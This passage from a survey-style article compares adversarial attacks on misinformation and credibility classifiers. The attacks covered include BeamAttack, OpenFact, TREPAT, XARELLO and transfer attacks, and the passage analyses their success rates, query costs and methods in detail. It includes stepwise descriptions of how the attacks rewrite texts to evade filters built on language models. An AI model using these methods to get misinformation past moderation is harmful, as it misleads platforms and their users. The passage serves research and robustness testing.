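| 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 82.8% | 313 |
| 7 | 92.3% | 15.1% | 83.0% | 411 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 83.1% | 516 |

Widening the beam from one text to ten gained 3.6 points but required five times as many queries. Nearly half of that gain came from adding the second text, which required only 49 extra queries. The share of changed words stayed almost the same, so the beam can't be the reason BeamAttack changes half as many words as TextFooler.

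Better candidates gained more than beam search did, and needed fewer extra queries. Adding BERT's suggestions to those from the embedding space gained 6.3 points with 39 more queries, in a test that probably used greedy search. If it did, the mixed candidates account for about two-thirds of BeamAttack's lead over TextFooler, and the beam accounts for the remaining 2.6 points while raising the number of queries from 140 to 650.

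### Beam size and branching factor in the extended BeamAttack

Fazla and colleagues tested much wider beams by attacking the RoBERTa victim on 30 propaganda sentences. They raised k from 10 to 100 and increased the branching factor b along with it, while keeping h fixed at 10.

| k and b | Success rate | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
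| 10 | 93% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 531 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1,334 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 3,657 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 7,152 |
| 80 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 11,375 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 16,500 |

At k = 10 the attack failed on two of the 30 sentences, and from k = 20 it never failed. All further improvement came from altered texts that stayed closer to the originals. This fits what Berger and colleagues found without constraints. A larger search is more likely to find a flip that needs only one or two changes, and it gives the final BLEURT comparison more candidates.

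Returns diminish quickly as the beam widens. Raising the beam width k from 10 to 60 added 0.09 to the score and about 6,600 queries per sentence, while raising it from 60 to 100 added another 0.02 and over 9,300 queries. Fazla and colleagues considered the 16,500 queries needed at k = 100 impractical on their hardware and settled on k = 60 for this task.

They attribute the improvement to beam size, but b rose at the same time. In a second test on the same 30 sentences, they kept k at 40 and varied only b. Comparing the two tests shows the effect of changing the beam size while b stays the same. Each cell gives the BODEGA score and the queries per sentence.

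| b | k = 40 | k equal to b |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.49 / 3,033 | 0.49 / 2,452 |
| 50 | 0.51 / 4,476 | 0.52 / 5,308 |
| 60 | 0.52 / 4,836 | 0.53 / 7,152 |
| 70 | 0.53 / 5,800 | 0.53 / 9,280 |

At a given b, the wider beam never gained more than about 0.01. With b = 70, widening it from 40 to 70 texts took 60% more queries for almost no gain. Raising b from 30 to 70 with the beam fixed at 40 gained 0.035, most of the improvement in the first test over the same range. The improvement in this range therefore came mainly from the extra candidates. The beam width k may well have a larger effect when beams are small, but Fazla and colleagues didn't vary k separately from b at those sizes. They also didn't test k = 1, so their results can't show how much better the attack is than a greedy search with the same candidates.

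The hypothesis count h mattered even less, since doubling it barely changed the score. But all of these tests used very few texts. Comparisons between settings are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because every setting was tested on the same sentences. A smaller search scored 0.53 against RoBERTa on the 30 propaganda sentences, but the final run on all 416, with k = 60 and b = 80, scored only 0.45. Query counts also varied with the sample. With h = 20, the attack averaged 37,576 queries per thread on the 20 rumour threads used to test h, but 15,458 with the same settings on the full set.

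### Queries and running time

The final runs against RoBERTa, the adversarially trained victim, show what the extended BeamAttack costs compared with BERT-ATTACK:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, queries per text | Extended BeamAttack, queries per text | Extended BeamAttack, seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 1,782 | 4,597 | 144 |
| Propaganda | 118 | 10,287 | 72 |
| Fact checking | 164 | 499 | 3.5 |
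| Rumours | 952 | 15,458 | Unknown |
| COVID-19 | 198 | 6,491 | 55 |

The ratio ranges from under three on news to 87 on propaganda. Part of the difference is that BERT-ATTACK tries few candidates before stopping, so it also flips fewer decisions on every task. The number of queries depends at least as much on how easily the victim classifier is fooled as on the size of the search. Fazla and colleagues used the same settings (k = 60, b = 80, h = 10) for propaganda and fact checking, yet propaganda took about 20 times as many queries.

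Weaker victim models take far fewer queries and much less time to attack. On propaganda, the attack averaged 593 queries and 1.5 seconds per sentence against the BiLSTM, and 1,373 queries and 12.6 seconds against BERT. Fazla and colleagues used smaller searches for the BiLSTM, but searches of the same size for BERT and RoBERTa.

The number of queries is only a rough guide to running time. Attacking a news article took twice as long as attacking a propaganda sentence, even though it needed fewer than half as many queries, because the victim classifier and the model that proposes candidates both take longer to process a long text.

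The published time for rumours with RoBERTa is the same, to the millisecond, as the time for propaganda. This is probably a copying error, since the total time divided by the time per text gives 416, the number of propaganda sentences, and there are only 415 rumour threads. The other 14 runs add up to about 59 hours, mostly on graphics processors that the data-science site Kaggle provides free. The 400 news articles with RoBERTa account for 16 of those hours. The total excludes the time spent choosing the settings, but it is still a modest amount of computing for a developer who wants to test a classifier before release.

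## How often credibility classifiers fail

One of these attacks will probably flip most of a typical research classifier's decisions. In the BODEGA tests, BERT-ATTACK flipped between 62% and 90% of decisions, depending on the task. The two best attacks from the InCrediblAE competition flipped at least 78% on every task against the BiLSTM and BERT classifiers. All these attacks had access to the classifier's scores and unlimited queries.

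### Early tests on fake news detectors

The first tests relied on manual edits. In *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) attacked Fakebox, a detector that scores articles by how closely their style resembles that of real news. They falsified real articles that Fakebox had rated as impartial. Replacing every "Walmart" with "Apple" in a political article lowered its score by only 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping subject and object, so that a gangster shot a policeman instead of the reverse, left the score unchanged. When they merged two unrelated articles that had scored 0.72 and 0.77, the result scored 0.86.

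The edits to these texts change the correct label from real to fake, and the detector errs by keeping its original decision, so the texts are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The tests show that a classifier trained on style misses altered facts, but they don't measure how easily a rewording could flip its decision. Zhou and colleagues also discuss single articles and give no overall success rate. Fakebox was unreliable even on unedited articles, rating 1,477 of 3,171 real ones as biased and only 1,159 as impartial.

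In the same year, Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on three fake news classifiers: BERT, a recurrent network, and a convolutional network, which detects telling short phrases. The classifiers' accuracy fell from between 94% and 98% to between 16% and 19%. Accuracy fell even lower on the four other classification datasets, which covered reviews and news topics, and no classifier stayed above 13.6%.

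The fake news classifiers resisted TextFooler better than the classifiers for other datasets, by a margin that depended on the model. The attack flipped about 80% of BERT's correct decisions on fake news, compared with 85% to 93% on the other datasets. For the two older networks, it flipped about 83% on fake news and at least 96% elsewhere. The fake news articles were on average about four times as long as even the IMDB reviews, so they may have contained more evidence for the attack to remove.

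Later work supports this explanation. Ali, Khan and colleagues (2021, *All Your Fake Detector are Belong to Us*) ran TextFooler, PWWS and two attacks that misspell words on four kinds of neural network, using three datasets. Detectors that took in more of the text were generally more robust. Recurrent networks were also more robust than the other designs, but none of the four was a pretrained model like BERT.

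Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, came closer to what a spreader of misinformation would do by trying to make classifiers label about 40 false statements as true. They attacked RoBERTa, BERTweet (a similar model trained on tweets) and Flair, which builds its word vectors from characters. The success rate averaged 65% across nine attacks and the three classifiers.

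That average understates the danger, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. The average includes CheckList, which mostly changes names, numbers and places and fooled RoBERTa on only 7.5% of the statements, while TextFooler fooled it on 92.5%.

Koenders and colleagues also concluded that Flair was less vulnerable than the other two models, with an average attack success rate of 55%, compared with 68% for RoBERTa and 72% for BERTweet. This holds for misspellings, where DeepWordBug flipped a third of the statements that Flair had classified correctly but about 90% for each of the other models. The advantage nearly disappears with TextFooler, which flipped 92% for Flair, 95% for RoBERTa and 100% for BERTweet. The sample was so small that these differences amount to two or three texts.

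*An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) cites the studies by Zhou, Ali and Koenders as evidence that fake news can evade detectors. But the success rates in these studies can't be compared, because each team used different data, classifiers and attacks. Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA to make such comparisons possible.

### BODEGA's 256 experiments

BODEGA tests eight attacks against four classifiers on four tasks, in both untargeted and targeted versions, for a total of 256 experiments. BERT-ATTACK did best overall.

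The table shows BERT-ATTACK's success rates against each victim classifier. In each cell, the first figure covers all texts (untargeted), and the second covers only non-credible texts that the victim had correctly flagged (targeted).

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 98% / 96% | 96% / 95% | 91% / 95% | 75% / 55% | 90% / 85% |
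| Fact checking | 86% / 85% | 77% / 62% | 83% / 76% | 85% / 80% | 83% / 76% |
| Propaganda | 80% / 94% | 70% / 79% | 72% / 85% | 67% / 78% | 72% / 84% |
| Rumours | 79% / 95% | 44% / 69% | 73% / 93% | 52% / 100% | 62% / 89% |

Przybyła and colleagues explain the differences between tasks mainly by the length and structure of the texts. In a news article, the attacker has hundreds of words to try changing, and the message is repeated so often that a few changes leave it intact. Each word matters more in a single sentence from the propaganda data, so changes are harder to hide. A rumour thread is also long, but each of its many posts may give the classifier some indication of how credible the news is, so the attacker may have to change many of them. Tweets also differ greatly from the well-formed text on which BERT was trained, which probably makes BERT's suggested replacements worse.

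Redundancy explains why an altered article still reads like the original, but not why its label is so easy to flip. An article that repeats its message presumably also repeats the features that make it look partisan, so the classifier should still detect them after a few changes. Przybyła and colleagues use the same argument to explain why rumours are hard to attack.

In the targeted setting, which covers only texts that the victims had correctly flagged, rumours were the easiest to flip, at 89% on average. BERT-ATTACK flipped every rumour that Gemma 7B had flagged, using about 200 queries per thread. The rumour threads that resisted untargeted attacks must therefore be mostly ones that the victim had labelled credible.

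On propaganda, as on rumours, BERT-ATTACK succeeded more often on flagged texts than on unflagged ones against every victim classifier. Class imbalance may be the cause, since only about a third of the rumour data and 29% of the propaganda data is labelled non-credible, compared with about half for news and fact checking. A classifier trained mostly on credible texts may default to "credible" and flag a text only when it detects particular warning signs. An attack could then unflag a text by removing a few of those signs, but would have to add some to get a credible text flagged.

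DeepWordBug's results fit this account. Its misspellings can remove warning signs but are unlikely to add any. Against the BiLSTM, it flipped 91% of the flagged rumours but only 24% of all threads. On fact checking, where the classes are balanced, the figures were 64% and 58%.

The 62% in the untargeted setting is therefore much too low an estimate for someone who wants to spread a rumour. The 89% is less precise, however, because the attack set contains only about 136 rumours and each victim classifier missed some of them.

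The effect of input length on robustness remains unclear. Przybyła and colleagues list long inputs as a risk factor, whereas Ali and colleagues found that longer inputs made detectors more robust. The BODEGA tasks also differ in subject, labels and difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. Ali and colleagues varied input length directly, so their result is better evidence.

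### Whether larger models resist better

Przybyła and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers often weren't harder to fool. The table gives the highest BODEGA score that any attack achieved against each victim in the targeted setting. A lower score means a more robust victim.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
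| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, was the easiest to attack on every task. Among the pretrained models, BERT was the most robust on three of the four tasks. The gap was widest on fact checking, where the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT (0.52 versus 0.41), although Gemma 7B classified unaltered texts better. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that classifiers based on new large language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors, and that smaller models may be the better choice where attacks are likely.

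The full results support the weaker conclusion that the larger models were not reliably safer. Gemma 7B resisted attacks far better than BERT on news. In the untargeted setting, it also did better on propaganda (0.44 compared with 0.50). In that setting, the two were almost level on rumours, and the gap on fact checking narrowed to 0.58 compared with 0.53.

The 27% also comes from a single attack. On targeted fact checking, five of the eight attacks scored lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Only BERT-ATTACK did much better against Gemma 7B, flipping 80% of the flagged claims compared with 62% against BERT. An attacker would pick BERT-ATTACK, so the highest score is the right one for judging risk, but one attack's result is weak evidence that larger models are more fragile in general.

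The larger models were much more robust to misspellings. In the untargeted fact-checking test, DeepWordBug flipped 58% of the BiLSTM's decisions and 53% of BERT's, but only 9% of Gemma 2B's and 6% of Gemma 7B's.

Some of the gap could also come from the less resource-intensive fine-tuning that Przybyła and colleagues used for the Gemma models, which included reduced numerical precision. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to the large language models that platforms now use for moderation.

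### The InCrediblAE competition

The eight attacks in BODEGA date from 2018 to 2020. InCrediblAE invited researchers to develop better ones. Each team received the texts to attack and code for querying the victim classifiers, then submitted its altered texts and the number of queries it had used. The organisers scored 53,544 altered texts, including those from two reference attacks, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug. The table gives the averages over all 15 combinations of task and victim.

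| Attack | Main method | Average BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Different word-level attacks for different tasks | 0.746 |
| TextTrojaners | Beam search (the extended BeamAttack) | 0.707 |
| TurQUaz | Genetic search over look-alike symbols and split words | 0.486 |
| Palöri | Word replacement with a masked language model | 0.478 |
| BERT-ATTACK (reference) | Greedy word replacement with BERT | 0.426 |
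| MMU_NLP | Look-alike symbols or replaced words | 0.385 |
| SINAI | Look-alike symbols | 0.351 |
| DeepWordBug (reference) | Misspellings | 0.268 |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners were far ahead of the other teams. The two were nearly tied against the BiLSTM, both averaging 0.78. About two-thirds of OpenFact's overall lead over TextTrojaners came from attacks on the adversarially trained RoBERTa, and the rest from attacks on BERT.

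SINAI had the lowest average score of any team across the 15 combinations of task and classifier, but it had the highest score of all on fact checking against both the BiLSTM and BERT (0.82 each). It flipped at least 97% of those decisions by replacing letters with symbols that look almost the same. On rumours, the same method flipped only 17% of the BiLSTM's decisions and 14% of BERT's.

The two leading teams improved on BERT-ATTACK in different ways on different tasks. On propaganda, they flipped many more decisions. On news, they had little room to do so because BERT-ATTACK already flipped 96% of BERT's decisions. OpenFact still raised the news score from 0.60 to 0.91, almost entirely by increasing average semantic similarity from 0.64 to 0.92.

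Better replacement words probably don't explain the whole gap in semantic similarity between older and newer attacks. Against the BiLSTM on news, BERT-ATTACK and TextTrojaners both left about 99% of the characters unchanged, yet their semantic similarity scores were 0.66 and 0.91, respectively. Many attacks split a text into words and rejoin it with different spacing or capital letters. Przybyła and colleagues designed the scoring to ignore such differences, but if some of them still affect BLEURT, the older attacks would lose points in every sentence of a long article. Success rates don't depend on BLEURT in this way, so they are safer for comparing old and new attacks on long texts.

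### How OpenFact combined attacks

Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) tried a series of changes to BERT-ATTACK in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*. They first increased the number of candidate replacements per word from 36 to 72 and accepted less likely ones. This raised the BODEGA score by at most 0.06 in any of the 15 combinations.

They then replaced the importance ranking with one that, like the ranking in PWWS, accounts for the available replacements. The new method tries 36 candidates for every word and ranks the words by the largest change any candidate causes.

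The reworked attack proceeds in rounds:

1. It replaces the highest-ranked word with its best candidate.
2. If the decision doesn't flip, it replaces the two highest-ranked words and no longer filters the candidates.
3. In each later round, it replaces one more word, up to seven, and considers more candidates per word.
4. In the last round, it also allows punctuation marks and digits as replacements.
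5. If the text still resists, a genetic algorithm takes over, with a population of 40 instead of the usual 20.

Handing failures to a second attack can only raise the success rate. If the first attack flips a share p of the texts and the second flips a share q of those that remain, the combined success rate is

p + (1 − p) × q

If one attack succeeded on 90% of texts and a second succeeded on 70% of the rest, together they would succeed on 97%. Two attacks combine best when they have different weaknesses, because the second needs to work only on the texts where the first failed. The second attack also adds queries only for those texts.

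Lewoniewski and colleagues built a second chain from a greedy synonym search followed by TextFooler. The greedy search takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, tests the effect of each substitution and keeps the best one. Finally, they tried CLARE, an existing attack that hides part of the text and asks a masked language model to fill the gap. Like PDBS, CLARE can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two neighbouring words.

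These are their results on fact checking with the BiLSTM as the victim:

| Attack | Success rate | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 86% | 0.60 |
| BERT-ATTACK with more candidates | 89% | 0.62 |
| Reworked BERT-ATTACK, then genetic algorithm | 100% | 0.71 |
| Greedy synonym search, then TextFooler | 93% | 0.75 |
| CLARE | 98% | 0.80 |

The chain that ended with the genetic algorithm flipped the classifier's decision on every text, while CLARE failed on 2% of them. The chain still had a lower BODEGA score than CLARE because the methods it tries last succeed by changing more of the text, which lowers the score's similarity factors.

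OpenFact only partly deserves its reputation as a combination of many attacks. Its competition scores match those of CLARE alone on propaganda, fact checking and COVID-19. On news and rumours, they match those of the greedy synonym search followed by TextFooler, because CLARE was too slow for Lewoniewski and colleagues to run on those two tasks in the time they had. The chain built on BERT-ATTACK doesn't appear to have contributed to the final scores.

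On news and rumours, OpenFact mainly used a greedy search, and it scored higher against BERT than TextTrojaners' beam search (0.91 compared with 0.85 on news, and 0.65 compared with 0.59 on rumours). This is consistent with Yoo and colleagues' earlier finding that letting a greedy search consider every word usually gains more than widening the beam. However, the two teams also used different candidate substitutions, so the search method may not explain the whole difference. OpenFact didn't report its number of queries, so the two attacks can't be compared on that measure.

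### The extended BeamAttack against its rivals

BeamAttack extends TextTrojaners' attack, and Fazla and colleagues published fuller results for it in 2025. The table compares how BeamAttack, BERT-ATTACK and OpenFact perform against the BiLSTM and BERT classifiers. Each cell gives the BODEGA score and the success rate.

| Task and victim | BERT-ATTACK | OpenFact | Extended BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
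| Hyperpartisan news, BiLSTM | 0.64 / 98% | 0.89 / 97% | 0.90 / 100% |
| Hyperpartisan news, BERT | 0.60 / 96% | 0.91 / 100% | 0.84 / 100% |
| Propaganda, BiLSTM | 0.53 / 80% | 0.65 / 94% | 0.70 / 97% |
| Propaganda, BERT | 0.43 / 70% | 0.68 / 97% | 0.69 / 98% |
| Fact checking, BiLSTM | 0.60 / 86% | 0.80 / 98% | 0.76 / 100% |
| Fact checking, BERT | 0.53 / 77% | 0.80 / 100% | 0.79 / 100% |
| Rumours, BiLSTM | 0.29 / 79% | 0.84 / 95% | 0.83 / 100% |
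| Rumours, BERT | 0.18 / 44% | 0.65 / 78% | 0.59 / 80% |
| COVID-19, BiLSTM | 0.50 / 84% | 0.72 / 91% | 0.72 / 99% |
| COVID-19, BERT | 0.42 / 74% | 0.72 / 91% | 0.71 / 98% |

The extended BeamAttack beat BERT-ATTACK on both measures in every row. The comparison somewhat favours BeamAttack, because Fazla and colleagues chose its settings separately for each combination but ran BERT-ATTACK with fixed settings and without its slow step for rare words. However, when Lewoniewski and colleagues gave BERT-ATTACK more candidates, its BODEGA score rose by far less than the differences between the two attacks in this table.

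The extended BeamAttack flipped at least as many decisions as OpenFact in every row, but its texts were often less similar to the originals. In Fazla and colleagues' own figures, OpenFact leads on BODEGA score in four of the five tasks against BERT, and in fact checking and rumours against the BiLSTM, although they write that their attack outperforms all others against both models.

TextTrojaners' only lead over OpenFact against BERT, on propaganda, depends on which results one uses. Przybyła and colleagues recorded a score of 0.62 with 4,097 queries per text in the competition, while the 2025 paper reports 0.69 with 1,373 queries. Scores for the other 14 combinations of task and classifier agree to within about 0.01, so the 2025 propaganda figures probably come from a new run with different settings. With the competition result, OpenFact would lead on all five tasks against BERT. The new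 score would raise TextTrojaners' competition average by only about 0.005, so the team would still have finished second.

The abstract of the 2025 paper also gives a success rate of over 99%, which is too high. The paper's analysis reports 6,503 successful adversarial examples from 6,693 attacks, or 97.16%. The success rate also averages about 97% across the 15 combinations, and it is 99% or more in nine of them.

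The attack failed on 190 texts, and roughly 137 of these were rumour threads classified by BERT or the adversarially trained RoBERTa. On rumour threads, it flipped 80% of BERT's decisions. Fazla and colleagues used a small search for this combination, keeping ten texts in the beam and trying ten candidates per word, but it still averaged 10,619 queries per thread. A larger search might have flipped more decisions, but it would have needed many more queries.

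The classifiers also differed in how many words the attacker had to change, which the success rates do not show. Against every classifier, successful attacks most often needed only one substitution. But successes with one to three changes were most common against the BiLSTM and least common against RoBERTa, while the order was reversed for four or more. The attacker therefore had to change more of the text to fool a stronger classifier, even where that classifier failed almost as often.

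In rumour detection, the measured failure rate of the BERT classifier also depended heavily on the attack. BERT-ATTACK flipped 44% of its decisions, and Przybyła and colleagues judged this task the hardest to attack. OpenFact and the extended BeamAttack flipped 78% and 80% of the same classifier's decisions on the same threads. A developer who had tested only with BERT-ATTACK would have concluded that the classifier withstood most attacks. The higher figures call for caution because they count every flip, including those where the new wording changed the meaning. Human raters found that such changes were common in the two leading teams' fact-checking texts.

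## Attacks with few queries or without scores

Most published attacks on credibility classifiers need dozens to thousands of attempts per text and an exact probability after each one. A platform is unlikely to give an attacker either. Platforms don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user, but Przybyła and colleagues, who developed the attack TREPAT with such limits in mind, estimate 10 to 100 a day, citing the help pages of two social media tools. The extended BeamAttack by Fazla and colleagues averaged 10,287 queries per propaganda sentence against RoBERTa, which would take almost seven months at 50 posts a day.

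The lack of probability scores is an even bigger obstacle to beam search. When a filter rejects a post, the attacker typically learns only that it was rejected. Without scores, the attacker can identify a word as important only if removing it alone flips the decision, and can't tell which texts to keep in the beam. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) criticises many attacks on misinformation detectors for assuming access to scores and for ignoring query limits and costs.

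TREPAT works with few queries but still needs the classifier's scores. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement on purpose so that platforms could test their own filters with the tool but attackers couldn't use it directly against those filters.

### How TREPAT rewrites a text

Przybyła and colleagues presented TREPAT at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. It doesn't try out replacements word by word. A language model rephrases the text, and TREPAT then looks for the few edits that are enough to flip the decision:

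1. It splits the text into fragments. It separates a claim from its evidence and cuts at line breaks and sentence ends. It also cuts at dashes, quotation marks, commas and colons if the resulting pieces have at least 60 characters. Small language models tended to leave out parts of long sentences, while very short fragments gave them too little context.
2. It asks a language model for five new versions of each fragment.
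3. It breaks each new version into small edits. An edit-distance algorithm finds the fewest words to add, delete or replace to get from the old fragment to the new one, and TREPAT merges neighbouring operations into one edit. It discards edits that only add or only delete words, since these often belong to a phrase that the model has moved elsewhere. It also discards very large edits.
4. It combines the edits by beam search with k = 5, keeping the five texts that most lower the probability of the original label. If it runs out of edits, the language model rephrases the best text so far.

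Przybyła and colleagues give the example "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A language model turned this into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The two versions differ by three edits: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". These edits can be applied alone or together in seven ways. If the first edit alone flips the classifier's decision, nine of the eleven original words remain. BERT-ATTACK couldn't have made the second edit, because it replaces single words and this edit turns three words into two.

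Six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters got similar scores, and Przybyła and colleagues picked OLMo 7B because it is the most open. The instruction mattered slightly more than the choice of model. Asking for a less formal style worked best on news and Wikipedia text, and asking for a more formal one worked best on tweets. Perhaps the classifiers had seen few texts in those styles, but nobody has tested this.

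### A test with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues allowed each attack 50 queries per text. They tested two variants of TREPAT, one that submits whole rephrasings and one that goes through all four steps. They also modified BERT-ATTACK to try words in random order, which saves the queries it normally uses to rank them. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and BODEGA score with BERT as the victim.

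| Task | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, random order | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, separate edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 35% / 0.23 | 35% / 0.23 | 24% / 0.17 | 56% / 0.16 | 39% / 0.23 |
| Fact checking | 31% / 0.23 | 17% / 0.12 | 10% / 0.09 | 64% / 0.38 | 44% / 0.33 |
| Rumours | 5% / 0.03 | 6% / 0.03 | 4% / 0.03 | 17% / 0.10 | 14% / 0.12 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0% / 0 | 11% / 0.07 | 0% / 0 | 30% / 0.26 | 19% / 0.17 |

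Across four victims and four tasks, one of the two TREPAT variants had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of 16 settings, including a tie with BERT-ATTACK on propaganda with BERT. The exception was propaganda with Gemma 7B, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.25 and TREPAT 0.24. An attacker would have to choose a variant in advance, though, and each alone beats all the older attacks in only 12 settings. Whole rephrasings do better on fact checking and news, but on propaganda they change so much of the sentence that the score is low even though they flip many predictions.

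BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack did not flip any news articles, whichever model was the victim. Ranking the words of an article takes several hundred queries, so both attacks reached the query cap before they replaced anything. Trying words in random order avoids these queries and let BERT-ATTACK flip 11% of the articles with BERT as the victim and 28% with Gemma 2B. But on fact checking, where 50 queries are just about enough for a ranking, random order nearly halved the success rate.

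The test disadvantages BeamAttack for the same reason. Przybyła and colleagues gave it the smallest settings its developers had considered: a beam of 10, 10 candidates per word and 5 successful texts to collect. If it ranks the words of a 24-word propaganda sentence by masking, it has 25 queries left. The first word takes 10 of them and the second could take up to 100, so the attack can make little use of its beam. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted BERT-ATTACK to the cap but not BeamAttack, for which they saw no equally obvious change. Trying the words in random order and stopping at the first success would seem just as easy in BeamAttack.

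Beam search can also work well with few queries. The second TREPAT variant is a beam search with a smaller beam and no ranking step. Przybyła and colleagues also varied the query cap and averaged the scores over all tasks and victims. Both TREPAT variants were clearly ahead at up to 100 queries, and BeamAttack took the lead only at 250.

### Which rewordings people preferred

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful texts with those of the best older attack in the same setting, usually one of the two versions of BERT-ATTACK. They saw the original and the two altered texts without knowing which attack had produced each one. They chose which altered text kept the meaning better and which sounded more natural. The percentages below leave out cases where they had no preference.

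| Task | Texts | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT preserved meaning better on every task. The differences in naturalness could be due to chance, particularly since the linguists agreed on naturalness only 63% of the time (75% for meaning). The judgements are also relative, so a text that preserves meaning better than its rival may still not preserve it well.

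Some examples show how low the standard was. In a sentence about the newspaper *The Guardian*, BERT-ATTACK replaced "Guardian" with "forward", while TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data". For the claim that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs, BERT-ATTACK wrote "six legs" and TREPAT "eight hooves!". TREPAT's typical fault is repetition. It described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as an "american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still true to the original claim. The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which is a problem when the original is propaganda. TREPAT's filters removed most of these euphemisms.

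### Learning one victim's weaknesses

TREPAT starts from scratch with each text. An organisation that spreads misinformation for years can instead learn which rewordings get past a particular filter. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, simulate this with XARELLO, an attack that is trained against one victim classifier before the real attack begins.

XARELLO learns by trial and error. In each attempt on a practice text, it makes up to five replacements, choosing from 20 candidates that BERT suggests at each position. A replacement that flips the decision earns a reward of 1. Any other replacement earns the amount by which it lowers the probability of the original label. From these rewards, a neural network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the value of making replacement a in text s:

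Q(s, a) ≈ reward + 0.5 × (highest Q available in the resulting text)

The second term rewards a replacement that achieves little by itself but makes a later flip possible. After practice, XARELLO makes the replacement with the highest Q at each step and submits the result.

The table compares XARELLO with BERT-ATTACK, with BERT as the victim and no cap on queries. The middle column shows XARELLO without any practice. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per text.

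| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, no practice | XARELLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 70% / 80 | 77% / 90 | 96% / 30 |
| Fact checking | 77% / 147 | 86% / 74 | 99.5% / 7 |
| Rumours | 44% / 774 | 33% / 764 | 44% / 632 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% / 648 | 56% / 600 | 58% / 564 |

On fact checking, practice cut the number of queries XARELLO needed from 74 to 7, few enough to go unnoticed on many platforms. Practice made almost no difference on news articles. These often fill the classifier's 512-token input, which gives over 10,000 possible replacements at each step, and five replacements seldom change the classifier's decision on a long article. XARELLO therefore rarely had a successful attack to learn from.

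The rumour results are very different when the attacker targets only posts that the victim has correctly flagged. Against BERT, XARELLO flipped the label on 88% of these posts, compared with 69% for BERT-ATTACK. Against the BiLSTM, XARELLO flipped the label on all of them, using about six queries per post.

These figures don't include the queries XARELLO makes during practice. For fact checking, it went through 3,200 texts 20 times, making five attempts at each text on every pass, with one to five replacements per attempt. If it submits the text after every replacement, this adds up to between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. It saves about 140 queries per text over BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to attack at least 2,300 texts to save as many queries as the practice used. No platform would tolerate that many test posts from one user. A real attacker would have to learn from far fewer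 attempts or practise on a copy of the filter.

The attacker also loses some or all of what XARELLO has learned when the platform changes its classifier. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that XARELLO may not be feasible if the platform updates the classifier often. They didn't test it on a retrained classifier, so it isn't known how much of the learning a routine update would undo.

### Attacking a substitute first

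An attacker with few queries or no scores can instead attack a substitute classifier in private, but this works only if adversarial examples transfer from one classifier to another. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła and colleagues defend releasing their code by writing that adversarial examples work only on the model they were made for.

Adversarial texts made to fool one classifier can also fool others. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, reports that misspellings made for one recurrent network lowered the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied transfer systematically and searched for a group of models that could be used together as substitutes for the target.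 Texts made with this group fooled almost all the other models. Zhu and colleagues found that film reviews altered by the original BeamAttack to fool BERT also fooled two older kinds of network, more often than reviews altered by other attacks did.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest transfer rates. The attack targets four substitute models at once and favors altered texts that still fool them after a further small change. It then submits the ten most promising texts to the victim model and counts as successful if any of them flips the decision. Against BERT, it succeeded on 59% of short news items, 70% of film-review sentences, and 93% and 99% of the longer reviews from Yelp and IMDB. Two older transfer attacks succeeded 13% to 43% of the time on the same data. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also fooled Google's commercial sentiment service 75% of the time and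 Alibaba's 64%.

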